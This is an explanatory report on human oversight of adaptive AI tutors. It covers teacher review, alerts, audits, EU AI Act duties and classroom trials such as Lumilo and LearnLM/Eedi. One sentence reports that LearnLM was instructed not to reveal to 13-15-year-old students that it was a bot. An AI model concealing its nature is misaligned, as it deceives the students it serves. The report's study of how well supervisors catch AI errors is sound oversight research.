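Teachers' limited time constrains oversight. Software can write a different problem for every student, but a teacher with 100 students can't spend four minutes on each version. Walkington and colleagues suggest that teachers could instead review problems that the AI generates from students' suggestions, or help train the system before students use it. They caution that including a teacher doesn't guarantee that she will check the output or that her checks will work.

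### What one teacher learned by asking

Al Rabanera, a high-school algebra teacher, objects that personalised instruction usually starts from students' low scores and missing skills. In *The future of personalized learning cannot be built on technology alone* (Rabanera, 2026), he writes that students arrive in his class with labels such as "remedial" and "unmotivated". Software that starts from those deficits may only reinforce the labels.

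Rabanera's example is a student he calls Kyle, who asked why he should learn something his phone could solve in two seconds. Rabanera asked what he cared about, and Kyle mentioned cars, music and making money. Rabanera then used AI to generate problems comparing car loans and monthly payments. As Kyle worked on them, Rabanera saw how he reasoned, where he got stuck and what kept him going. Rabanera thought Kyle's confidence improved.

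This is one teacher's account of one student, with no test before or after, and the attention may have helped Kyle as much as the car loans did. It does show that a log can leave out a student's reasons. Dilan's software recorded that he abandoned half of his word problems, but not why. He might have found them pointless, hard to read or too long. A teacher could find out in a minute by asking him, and each answer would call for a different lesson.

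### Surveys of teachers and students

Surveys can show how common an experience is if they ask about it, but most recent ones ask about AI use in general, which includes writing emails and planning lessons as well as adaptive instruction.

In a Gallup survey, 59% of American school educators had used AI tools in the previous year, and 64% of those users, or about 38% of all educators, said this had freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Use seems to have levelled off, according to an EdWeek Research Center survey cited in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026). Saving time benefits teachers, but it does not show whether the software chose suitable work for their students.

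Aniefuna reports that in a government survey published in June 2025, between 40% and 46% of public school leaders, depending on the grade level, said that at least a few of their teachers used AI to create tailored materials. The percentage of teachers who do so could be much lower, because a school with three such teachers counts the same as one with thirty. School leaders also may not know what every teacher does.

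Evidence on students' opinions comes partly from companies that sell to them. Quizlet's *AI hype fades, but students still want smarter study tools* (2026) reports growing scepticism about AI in education among students, many of whom still want better study tools. Quizlet makes study tools, so the finding of scepticism is more credible than the finding of demand, which suits its business. Neither finding separates students who distrust the software's choice of lessons from those who worry about cheating or wrong answers.

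None of these figures measures how often teachers disagree with a recommendation. A useful survey would ask teachers how many recommendations they saw in the past week, how many they thought were wrong, and how many they changed. The last two numbers could differ a lot, since a teacher may disagree but lack the time or permission to act. Logs record only the changes. Teachers rarely overrode the software in RAND's algebra trial, which could mean that they nearly always agreed with it or that they seldom looked at its recommendations.

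## Forms of human oversight proposed and required by law

Human oversight means any arrangement that lets a person understand, check, change or stop the system's decisions. The main forms differ in who acts and when.

| Form | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before delivery | Teacher | Before the student sees the task |
| Alerts with override | Teacher | During or soon after the work, when a rule raises a flag |
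| Open learner model | Student | Whenever the student looks at it |
| Scheduled checks | Teacher | Every few weeks, for the whole class |
| Audits by group | Developer, school authority or outside researcher | Once or twice a year, and after major updates |

Dilan's two cases, the rejected decimals and the missing word problems, are a useful test of each form.

### Approval before delivery

In one form of oversight, the software proposes a task, and a teacher approves it, edits it or picks another before the student gets it. The teachers who used a chatbot to rewrite problems for Walkington and colleagues worked roughly this way.

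Approval catches faults in the task itself, such as an absurd story or a question with two right answers. A teacher who knows the class may also notice that a task is far too easy for a particular pupil.

Approval is much worse at catching misjudgement. The equation 4x = 2 is a good task, and a teacher can't tell from it that Dilan could already solve it last month. Approval also misses narrowing, because each of his forty equations is acceptable by itself. A teacher who approved a week's plan at once would more easily see that it contained no word problems. But then the software couldn't respond on Tuesday to what he did on Monday, which is much of the reason for using it.

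### Alerts with override

With alerts, the software delivers tasks without waiting and asks for help only in some cases:

1. It applies a rule to each student's record, such as ten problems on one skill without three right answers in a row.
2. When a student meets the rule, the teacher gets an alert with the student's name and the skill.
3. The teacher looks at the work or talks to the student.
4. She accepts the software's next step or overrides it, meaning that she replaces its decision with her own.
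5. The software records what she did.

This rule would flag Dilan once the answer key had rejected enough of his decimals. If the alert lists his answers, the teacher sees ".5", ".25" and ".75" and understands the problem in seconds, but if it contains only the words "struggling with one-step equations", she may well give him more help with equations.

Alerts miss any error that doesn't trigger a rule. A student whose estimate is too high moves on smoothly and looks like a success. So does the Dilan who gets 91% bare equations in a month, because he finishes nearly all of them. A rule about variety would catch him, for example by flagging any student with more than 80% of a month's tasks of a single type. But each new rule also brings false alarms, which take up the time that alerts are supposed to save.

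### The time that review takes

Suppose the software makes 20 decisions a week about each student's path in a class of 30. A teacher who spends 30 seconds on each of these 600 decisions needs five hours a week to review them all. A secondary-school teacher with five such classes would need 25 hours. Thirty seconds is enough to read the task and the estimate behind it, but probably not to study the student's working.

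If the software flags 5% of the 600 decisions, the teacher has 30 to review, which takes 15 minutes. The other 570 go ahead unreviewed, and the number of errors among them depends on how accurate the flags are. If 30 of the 600 decisions are wrong, flags placed at random would catch one or two of them. A good detector might catch 18 and miss 12.

A teacher can estimate how many errors the flags miss by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged decisions. A sample of 30 takes another 15 minutes to review and has a 48% chance of including at least one of those 12 errors. One week's sample is therefore weak evidence, but ten weekly samples with the same error rate would include about six errors, enough to show that the flags miss some, provided the teacher recognises them.

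### A learner model the student can contest

An open learner model shows students the system's estimates of them. The Carnegie Mellon tutors did this with on-screen skill bars, which students could see but not dispute. In the mid-1990s the researchers Susan Bull and Helen Pain went further with Mr Collins, a program for learners of Portuguese. It displayed its confidence in the student's knowledge beside the student's own confidence, and when the two differed, the student could argue for a change or take a short test.

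In a modern version, Dilan might open his page and see that the system puts his chance of knowing one-step equations at 0.22. He selects "I disagree" and looks at the answers the estimate is based on. He can then point out an answer he thinks was right, or ask for new problems. If he still disputes the estimate, the case goes to his teacher.

Whether the appeal helps Dilan depends on the new problems. If they have whole-number solutions, he gets them right, and two correct answers raise his estimate to 0.90. If they have fractional solutions and the system marks them with the same answer key, he fails again, and his estimate falls to 0.18 after one problem. Showing him the rejected ".5" beside the expected "1/2" would be a better remedy than another test, because he could see at once that the two are equal.

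Students are well placed to contest an estimate that is too low, and they can explain why they gave up on a word problem. But they have little reason to contest an estimate that is too high, and a student who lacks a skill may not know it. Dilan dislikes word problems, so he will not complain about getting too few. Confident students may also appeal more often than hesitant ones with equally good grounds, so the corrections could favour confident students.

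Some systems let students give feedback on the tutor's replies rather than on its estimates. Tarun, Du and colleagues tested one for an object-oriented design course in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems for Adaptive Learning Using Generative AI* (2025). Students first described their experience and goals in a questionnaire. They could then rate each reply from "Excellent" to "Terrible", and the system passed the rating to the language model with the next question. In about 200 exchanges over eight sessions, students left only 19 ratings, five of them negative.

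A GPT-based evaluator scored the replies for how well they fitted the student's background, preferences and feedback. Replies that used the questionnaire alone averaged 5.43 out of 10, and those that also used ratings averaged 4.55. This is a drop, although Tarun and colleagues describe it as a modest gain. The ratings may not have caused it. If each of the 19 ratings affected only the next reply, it would have had to lower that reply's score by about nine points, which is nearly impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper's results include no measure of learning, even though its abstract mentions better learning outcomes. The firmest finding is that students seldom used the buttons, so if a system relies on students to report its mistakes, they may report very few.

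### Scheduled checks with fresh questions

A scheduled check compares the learner model with evidence from outside the software:

1. Every few weeks, the teacher picks some skills that the software counts as mastered, some that it counts as missing and some that students have hardly practised.
2. The class answers questions it hasn't seen before, preferably in a different format from the software's.
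3. A person marks the answers, or at least a different grader from the one in the software.
4. The teacher compares the marks with the estimates and looks into large differences.

Every student takes the check, whereas the probes that Kamalov and colleagues simulated go only to students who fall behind their cohort. The check can therefore catch estimates that are too high as well as too low. It can also reveal skills that students have since forgotten and habits that work only in the software's interface. If it includes word problems, it will show what the Dilan with the narrow path has not learned.

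Even a few questions can be informative about one skill. With the slip and guess probabilities from Dilan's example (0.10 and 0.20), a student who has the skill gets at least three of four questions right 95% of the time, compared with 3% for a student who lacks it. But testing ten skills this way takes 40 questions, so a check in one lesson can cover only part of the course.

The check misses errors in anything it doesn't test, and it comes so late that Dilan could spend three weeks on equations he already knows before anyone finds out. The check also fails if the school marks it with the software's own answer key, which would reject his decimals again.

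### Audits by group

Some errors are spread too thinly for any teacher to notice. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers from students who write in a second language, and each of these students gives 20 correct answers a week. A class with three such students will have three wrongly rejected answers a week among hundreds of others, while a district with 3,000 such students will have 3,000 a week.

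To find the pattern, an auditor chooses the groups in advance and collects records of who belongs to each. She has people re-mark a sample of answers, then compares how often and in which direction the software was wrong about each group. She should also compare what each group received, such as the share of remedial tasks and the number of problems students did before moving on. If there is a gap, the developer finds and fixes the cause, and the auditor repeats the comparison.

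An audit can't examine groups that the records leave out. It won't find Dilan, for example, because schools don't record which students prefer decimals. It can also miss a real gap when a group is small, and without the re-marking it would miss grading errors too.

### Where a correction goes

After someone finds an error, the correction can change one task, the student's estimate, or the model and rules that apply to everyone.

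Suppose Dilan's teacher replaces his next equation with a harder problem. His estimate is still 0.22, so the software returns to easy equations after that one task. If she instead raises his estimate to 0.90, his tasks improve until the answer key rejects another decimal. The estimate then drops to 0.60, and a second rejected decimal lowers it to 0.28, nearly undoing her correction.

A lasting fix has to change the answer key. Once the key accepts ".5", the developer can re-mark old answers and recalculate the estimates for every student who had the same trouble. The developer should also refit the model to the corrected grades. In the case where Dilan gets too few word problems, the estimate needs no correction. The teacher can assign a word problem today, but Dilan will keep getting them only if the rule for choosing tasks changes.

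Developers can also use overrides as training data, so that the software learns to choose as teachers would, but it may also learn the teachers' biases. In a hypothetical group of 200 students who are all ready for harder work, half are fluent writers and half are second-language writers. The software recommends moving all of them on, but teachers hold back 5 of the fluent writers and 20 of the second-language writers. A model trained to reproduce these final decisions will learn to move on 95% of the fluent writers and 80% of the second-language writers. This can happen even if the training data doesn't record which group each student belongs to, as long as the model can detect the difference from their writing. Teachers will then see fewer recommendations to move second-language writers on, and so will have fewer chances to correct the bias.

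An override can also have little to do with what the student knows. In RAND's algebra trial, teachers often moved a student on when most of the class had already finished the section. A model trained on those moves might classify the students as having mastered the material.

Decisions that nobody changed are even harder to interpret. If a teacher reviews 30 of 600 decisions and changes three, software that counts the rest as approved will record 597 approvals, although no one looked at 570 of them. The software can avoid this by logging which decisions the teacher opened. It can also ask for a short reason when she changes one. Before training on overrides, the developer can check them against later tests to see whether the teacher or the software was right.

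### Which adaptive systems EU law treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. In the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, point 3(b) of that list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".

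On that wording, Dilan's tutor looks high-risk, because it judges whether he has learned a skill and uses the result to steer his learning. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret point 3(b) more narrowly, as covering only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course or other formal unit. On this reading, point 3(b) does not cover systems used only for formative evaluation, which goes on throughout a course to help students improve.

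Point 3(c) covers systems that assess the level of education a person will receive or can access. The Commission includes software that determines the right level of course, programme or training module for a student to take next. The draft's examples, applied to a few kinds of software, give these results:

| What the software does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Adjusts the difficulty of Dilan's exercises to his performance | Not high-risk |
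| Tracks engagement and progress for his teacher | Not high-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that his teacher also uses for grades | High-risk, point 3(b) |
| Recommends whether he joins the beginner or advanced class | High-risk, point 3(c) |
| Adapts material, pace and format for a student with dyslexia, without affecting grades | Not high-risk |
| Recommends which special-education programme a student should enter | High-risk, point 3(c) |

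The Commission's draft limits point 3(b) to summative evaluation. This is hard to reconcile with the point's words about steering, since most steering happens during a course and is formative. The draft itself mentions automatic steering towards remedial or more advanced material as a use of evaluation results, shortly before it sets this limit. The Commission's separate advice for teachers also seems less definite. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* reports that the advice includes some systems for tracking student progress among those that may be high-risk.

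The draft's examples also leave the distinction between an exercise and a module unclear. If the software keeps word problems locked until Dilan has mastered equations, a vendor could call this adjusting the difficulty, while a parent could call it deciding which module he takes next.

The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. The final version will not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, although national regulators are expected to follow the Commission's.

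### The exemption and the rule on profiling

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it does no more than one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as working out a weighted average of grades that teachers have given;
- improve the result of work a person has finished, such as checking an exam paper for ambiguous wording;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher who suddenly starts marking more harshly, without replacing human judgement;
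- prepare for an assessment, such as drafting questions for a teacher to ask.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides for itself whether the system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, register the system, and give regulators the documents if they ask.

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, interests or likely behaviour. A learner model does this almost by definition. The European Commission expects that listed education systems will often involve profiling, which makes them high-risk even if they meet one of the four conditions.

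But profiling only removes the exemption and doesn't put a system on the list. Although Dilan's tutor profiles him with every answer, it isn't high-risk under the draft, because adjusting the difficulty of exercises falls outside point 3.

Teacher review doesn't change the classification either. Software that recommends a class for each student is still high-risk if teachers can reject the recommendation, because the Commission looks at the system's purpose. It argues that a badly designed system could misclassify students and harm their long-term prospects even when staff make the final decision.

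### What the oversight duties require

High-risk systems must meet the design requirements of Article 14. The provider must build the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
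- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious problems, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must tell them that it is using the system.

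These duties come closest to alerts with override. They do not require a teacher to approve every decision, and they set no minimum time for review. A school that gave one teacher 15 minutes a week to review 600 decisions might be breaking Article 26, since she would have authority but hardly any support. A regulator or court would have to decide.

Under Article 15 of the Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning in use must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs, which could apply to training on overrides. Public schools and other bodies that provide public services will have to assess the effects on people's rights before they start using a high-risk system listed in Annex III. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

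The Act gives students no general right to inspect and dispute a learner model, but European data protection law offers a slower way to do so. Dilan's parents can ask the school or company for the personal data it holds about him, which should normally include its estimates, and ask it to correct inaccurate data. If a decision with serious effects was fully automatic, they can usually demand that a person review it. The choice of his next equation would hardly count as such a decision, but his place in a course might.

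If the final guidelines keep the draft's position, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to most everyday adaptive tutoring. Schools that use it will still have to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to use AI systems in an informed way. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, weakened this duty. It requires organisations to take measures to develop these skills but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

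### New dates and older systems

The duties for high-risk education systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, published nine days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national regulators. The standards are meant to give providers a recognised way to meet the requirements. Only one, on quality management, was ready by October 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

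Older products may stay outside the rules for longer. A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The same applies to new copies of the unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which should cover software made for many state schools. A private school could keep using an unchanged placement tool indefinitely without the new safeguards.

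The amendment also makes some group audits easier. Data on ethnicity, disability and health have special legal protection, so an auditor may be barred from using them, even to look for bias. A new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. This includes systems that are not high-risk, although the article doesn't require bias checks for them. Anyone who processes data under the article must secure them, delete them afterwards and not pass them to anyone else. The ban on sharing could make it hard for a school to send disability records to a vendor for an audit.

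### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page confirms. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Human oversight, such as a teacher's approval, doesn't make a banned system legal.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way a person types. Using a camera to detect boredom in a classroom is therefore illegal. A detector that infers boredom from hint requests and wrong answers is probably legal, although it may be no more accurate. A detector that also uses typing rhythm would be much legally riskier for the vendor.

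### Guidance in the UK, the US and from UNESCO

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Department for Education's policy on generative AI makes schools and their staff responsible for checking what the tools produce, and its product safety standards describe the filtering, monitoring and testing it expects from vendors. Neither document is law, and because both concern generative AI, they are less relevant to a tutor that selects exercises from a fixed bank. UK data protection law is binding and gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

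In the United States, the Department of Education told schools in a July 2025 letter that they could spend federal grants on adaptive learning materials and AI tutoring. It said AI should support teachers, not replace them, and that parents should be involved. The letter is guidance and creates no new oversight duties, so the binding rules are still those in older laws. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, parents can inspect their child's education records at any school that receives federal education funds, and can ask the school to amend inaccurate ones. This could help Dilan's parents if the school keeps his estimates as part of his record. However, parents can use the law to correct recording errors but not to challenge a grade or a teacher's judgement, and it isn't clear which of these an automated estimate most resembles.

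UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, has the widest reach but the least legal force. Its member states agreed in a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI that people must keep ultimate responsibility for what AI systems do. In its 2023 guidance on generative AI in education, UNESCO asks governments to protect the agency of teachers and students, and suggests a minimum age of 13 for using these tools independently. Neither document is binding, so they affect a classroom only when a government or school chooses to apply them.

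## Trials of teacher oversight

The AI Act's oversight duties rest on the assumption that a person who can override a system will notice when it is wrong. Few researchers have tested this in classrooms. Two experiments measured whether students learn more when a teacher or tutor oversees adaptive software, and a third study recorded how an instructor used her controls. Teachers could not change a student's learning path in any of the three studies. The evidence on such changes comes from the logs of RAND's algebra trial.

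### Smart glasses in 18 classrooms

Lumilo is a pair of glasses that overlay computer images on the wearer's view of the room. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon designed it with teachers whose classes use tutoring software. The teacher sees an icon above each student's head. A red question mark means that the student seems unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software. A "Zzz" appears after two minutes without work, according to The Hechinger Report, and another alert marks students who click through hints too quickly. The teacher can select a student to see which skills are causing trouble, with examples of recent errors.

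The glasses alerted the teacher, who could then go and talk to a student, but they gave her no way to correct the learner model or change the next problem.

Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, describe an experiment with 343 middle-school students in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions:

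- The teacher wore the full version of Lumilo.
- The teacher wore glasses that showed no analytics but let her view any student's screen from a distance.
- The teacher wore no glasses and walked around the room as usual.

Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with an adaptive tutor for two lessons, and then took another test. The analysis covered the 286 students who attended throughout. They learned most when the teacher had the full version of the glasses and least when the teacher had no glasses. Holstein and Aleven plot the gains but do not state an effect size.

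More than half of the improvement also appeared with the limited glasses, according to The Hechinger Report, so the live analytics account for less than half of the gain. Students worked harder and gamed the system less when they saw their teacher wearing the glasses, whether or not she was using them. Holstein expects that effect to fade as the novelty wears off, and he advises schools not to take it as a reason to watch students more. The limited glasses also let a teacher see any screen from across the room, which may have improved the help she gave. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of students seeing the glasses.

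Teachers with the analytics spent much more of their time with students who scored low on the first test, and those students gained more than similar students in the other two conditions. Students who scored high did about as well in all three conditions. In the classes without analytics, students who already knew more tended to gain more from the software.

Teachers also caught some misreadings. During a pilot, Lumilo flagged a seventh-grader as off task. The teacher thought this was out of character, asked what was wrong, and learned that the student had just been through a break-up. In another pilot class, an alert flagged a student for possible hint abuse. The teacher knew the student well enough to doubt the alert, and found that the student was colour-blind and couldn't see the red and green that marked answers wrong or right. As with Dilan's trouble with decimals, the log recorded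 the clicks accurately, and the cause lay in the software.

The experiment lasted only a few lessons on one topic, and every teacher had at least five years' experience and had used AI tutors before. The pandemic stopped a planned national study. A federal grant of almost $2 million, described in IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), now pays for developing and pilot testing a new tool for smart glasses until June 2027.

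### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

Lumilo's teachers saw problems after they had begun. In May and June 2025, Google and the mathematics platform Eedi tried approval before delivery, with a qualified teacher checking every message an AI tutor drafted. The tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained further for teaching. The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, report on 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, who used Eedi for an hour a week. The trial worked like this:

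1. A student answered the first question in a short unit incorrectly.
2. If she was one of the 91 students in the comparison group, she got a pre-written hint matched to her wrong answer. If she was one of the other 74, she entered a chat with a tutor.
3. The platform randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM with a human tutor supervising.
4. In the supervised chats, the tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it.
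5. The student tried the question again and later moved to the next unit.

Seventeen tutors did both jobs, often on the same day. Students saw the same chat window in both cases. They knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. A student therefore had no particular reason to be more sceptical of one chat than another.

### What the tutors changed

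LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, and the figure rises to 76.4% with edits of one or two characters, which nearly always removed or swapped an emoji. They changed 926 drafts in all, by a median of 59 characters. The researchers and two expert tutors sorted the changes by their main purpose:

| Purpose | Share of changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | Explaining why an answer was right instead of asking the student to explain it |
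| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | Asking how many students were in the class, not what "subtracting 0 from 20" meant |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | Opening with "Great" instead of "Okay" |

All five tutors who gave interviews raised the pacing problem. LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had found the answer, and students got frustrated and lost interest. Cutting the questions short may keep a student working, but it may also remove the effort of explaining, which could have helped the student remember. The number of pacing edits shows how often tutors disagreed with LearnLM, but it can't be used to determine who was right because the researchers didn't compare what students learned from edited and unedited drafts.

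Only five drafts contained factual errors, and none was harmful. Two misstated which answer a student had picked. In one, LearnLM wrote that the student had chosen "Certain" when the student had picked "Impossible". The tutors corrected all five.

However, that count would miss any error that a tutor approved, because the reviewers coded the drafts that tutors had changed. If tutors caught half of the errors, there were ten in all, or under 0.3% of the drafts. If they caught one in ten, there were 50, or 1.4%. LearnLM was probably accurate either way, but the trial provides little evidence on how well tutors catch mistakes, since at least 12 of the 17 tutors never corrected a factual error.

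### How the students did

The researchers measured three outcomes after each hint or chat, adjusting for students' earlier performance:

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

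Students corrected the original mistake far more often after either kind of chat than after a hint. The hint figures could exaggerate the gap somewhat because they include students who cancelled a chat, who may have been less willing to work.

The last row matters most, because a student can correct an answer with a tutor's help and still struggle with the next topic. On this measure, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was better. The result is promising, but the interval includes zero, and the comparison included 328 supervised sessions and 376 with a human alone. Among students who had needed no help on the previous unit, the success rate was 69.0%.

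This measure also covers only students who reached the next unit on the same day. Since students in the tutoring group switched between the two kinds of chat, the trial couldn't measure the effect of using either one for months. Some tutors said they had learned new ways to ask questions from LearnLM's drafts. If tutors used these methods when working alone, the true difference could be larger than 5.5 points.

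### The group that was missing

No student in the trial used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the 66.2% is the result of the model and the tutor together, and there is no figure for the model alone to compare it with. The published results are consistent with supervision adding very little, given how few errors the tutors found, or adding a lot, if students would otherwise have given up on the chats when LearnLM kept questioning them.

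The tutors reviewed messages but did not review learning paths. Eedi arranges its units in sequences of five, and nobody asked the tutors whether a student should be in a particular sequence.

The learner model also influenced LearnLM's messages. Eedi predicted each student's quiz score and put an instruction based on it into LearnLM's prompt. LearnLM was to help with more advanced concepts if the predicted score was 80% or more, and to use brief, simple language if it was below 50%. If the prediction is too low, a capable student gets simple messages in every chat, and each one looks like considerate teaching. A tutor would need to compare the messages with the student's past work to see the problem.

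### An instructor with four settings

Checking every message takes a tutor's constant attention. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClassAid*, tested a cheaper arrangement, in which the AI replies to students immediately and the instructor controls what kind of help it gives. Their system has four modes: hints only, direct help with code, an automatic choice between the two, and silence. It also alerts the instructor when one of these things happens:

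- The AI gives a student direct help three times in a row in automatic mode.
- A student marks three replies in one task with a "dislike".
- A student finishes a task in under three minutes, which may mean that the student put little thought into it.

An instructor and two teaching assistants used ClassAid for one 75-minute session with 54 graduate students learning to write code for charts. They changed ClassAid's mode for groups or the whole class eight times. Everyone began with hints only. When nobody had finished the first task after ten minutes, the staff switched to automatic mode. Once half the class had finished, they gave direct help to those still struggling. They returned to hints for the second task.

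The system raised only 15 alerts, and the staff dealt with 12 of them. On their own initiative, they also read the logs of 46 students and changed the mode for 22. Five students got help in person. The instructor silenced the AI for one student who kept asking it for answers, and when the student asked why, the two discussed the value of thinking independently. The instructor also realised from the dashboard that she had forgotten to explain a concept, because many students were making the same mistake with it.

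As in the test by Tarun and colleagues, students seldom used the rating buttons. They rated 53 of 1,107 replies, and 24 of those ratings were dislikes, so few students could have given three dislikes in one task.

The session run by Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, so it shows that staff can use such controls but not whether students learn more when they do. It also had one staff member for every 18 adult students. A schoolteacher alone with 30 pupils would have less time to read logs and would depend more on the alerts.

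### Overrides in the algebra trial

In RAND's algebra trial, teachers could change a student's path by moving them to another section, but they rarely did. *Mastery Learning in Practice* uses records from 18 high schools to estimate what those moves depended on.

Differences between schools accounted for 30% of the variation in overrides in the first year and 43% in the second, and differences between states for about another 20%. Differences between individual students accounted for only 3% in the first year and 1% in the second, so most overrides look more like school policy than attempts to help particular students whom the software kept misjudging. In Texas, the share of sections that ended with a teacher moving the student out rose from 3% to 14% in the second year, and teachers often moved many students out of the same section on one day. In Michigan, teachers moved nearly everyone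 out of certain sections. In the first year, 991 of the 1,082 moves came between January and June, when state exams were approaching.

Teachers seldom used the override to send students back when the software had moved them on without mastery. In the standard algebra sequence, about half of teachers' moves in the first year and a quarter in the second took students to the next unit, while only 2% and 8% returned them to an earlier one. The software moved students on without mastery in 13% of sections in the first year and 15% in the second, after they ran out of problems. Teachers may have helped those students away from the computer, which the logs wouldn't record.

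### Which students get a teacher's attention

Teacher oversight also depends on which students the teacher chooses to check. Before the glasses experiment, the Lumilo researchers had measured how long four teachers spent with each student in seven classes that used the same equation tutor. All four teachers said they tried to spend most of their time with students they expected to struggle. The researchers found no significant relationship between the time a student got and either test score, though with so few teachers they could have missed a modest one.

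A larger study, *Who to Help?*, used a school year of records from 15 classrooms, covering 1.6 million student actions. Teachers mostly went to students who were idle, whereas students asked the software for help mostly when they were struggling. A teacher can see from across the room that a student is idle, but a student getting every problem wrong looks much like one getting them right. Students who received more help also learned faster in the software. This could mean that the help worked, or that teachers gave more of it to quick learners.

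Habit may play a part too. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Borchers and colleagues (2026) followed teachers' interventions from one session to the next. Teachers were more likely to help students they had helped before, according to NC State (2026), Jin's university. That is reasonable if those students still need help, and Jin notes that teachers have their own definitions of fairness and need. But a student like Dilan, who works steadily and has never needed much help, could wait longer for a teacher if he started to struggle.

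These findings concern teachers' attention, but teachers can also misjudge the work they look at. To test for prejudice, researchers could give teachers identical work under different students' names and compare the levels they recommend. Better rules for directing attention might help, but there is little evidence about which ones work. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* notes that it isn't clear whether tutors should approach struggling students or wait for them to ask for help.

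### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Adding a person to a system can make its decisions worse. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more of how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors, apparently because they had too much information. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, online workers helped a program assess the risk posed by criminal defendants, and the combined predictions were less accurate than the program's own. But in radiology, doctors and an AI system have diagnosed more accurately together than either did alone.

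Holstein and Aleven think expertise explains part of the difference, since online workers can't be expected to judge criminal cases well. Teachers know their subject and their students, so they may avoid both failures. Even so, the first experiment suggests that a fuller explanation of the learner model on a teacher's dashboard could make the model's mistakes harder to see. Teachers using Lumilo found it more useful to see a few of the student's actual errors beside the diagnosis, and they often used these to question it.

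A tutor who sends 74% of drafts unchanged may be reading them carefully and agreeing, or may have stopped reading them. Researchers could find out which by planting mistakes. If they slip 40 wrong recommendations into a teacher's normal queue and she catches 30, her measured catch rate is 75%, though her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. They should also count how many good recommendations she rejects, since a teacher who rejects everything would catch all 40 mistakes.

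A second test would measure automation bias. Researchers would show one group of teachers only Dilan's written answers, and another group the same answers with the software's estimate of 0.22 beside them. If 90% of the first group said he could solve one-step equations and only 60% of the second group did, the estimate would have misled 30 teachers in every hundred. Researchers could run this test using old student work that experts have already marked, without a classroom or new software.

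### AI tutors without a supervisor

Trials of AI tutors outside this small group give mixed results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis of one of them, estimates that students with an AI tutor scored about 0.7 points higher on the final test than students in an active-learning class (95% interval 0.48 to 0.95). This was an improvement of about 20% for a typical student. But the LearnLM team cite research, including a study in high-school mathematics, in which AI tools without teaching safeguards harmed learning.

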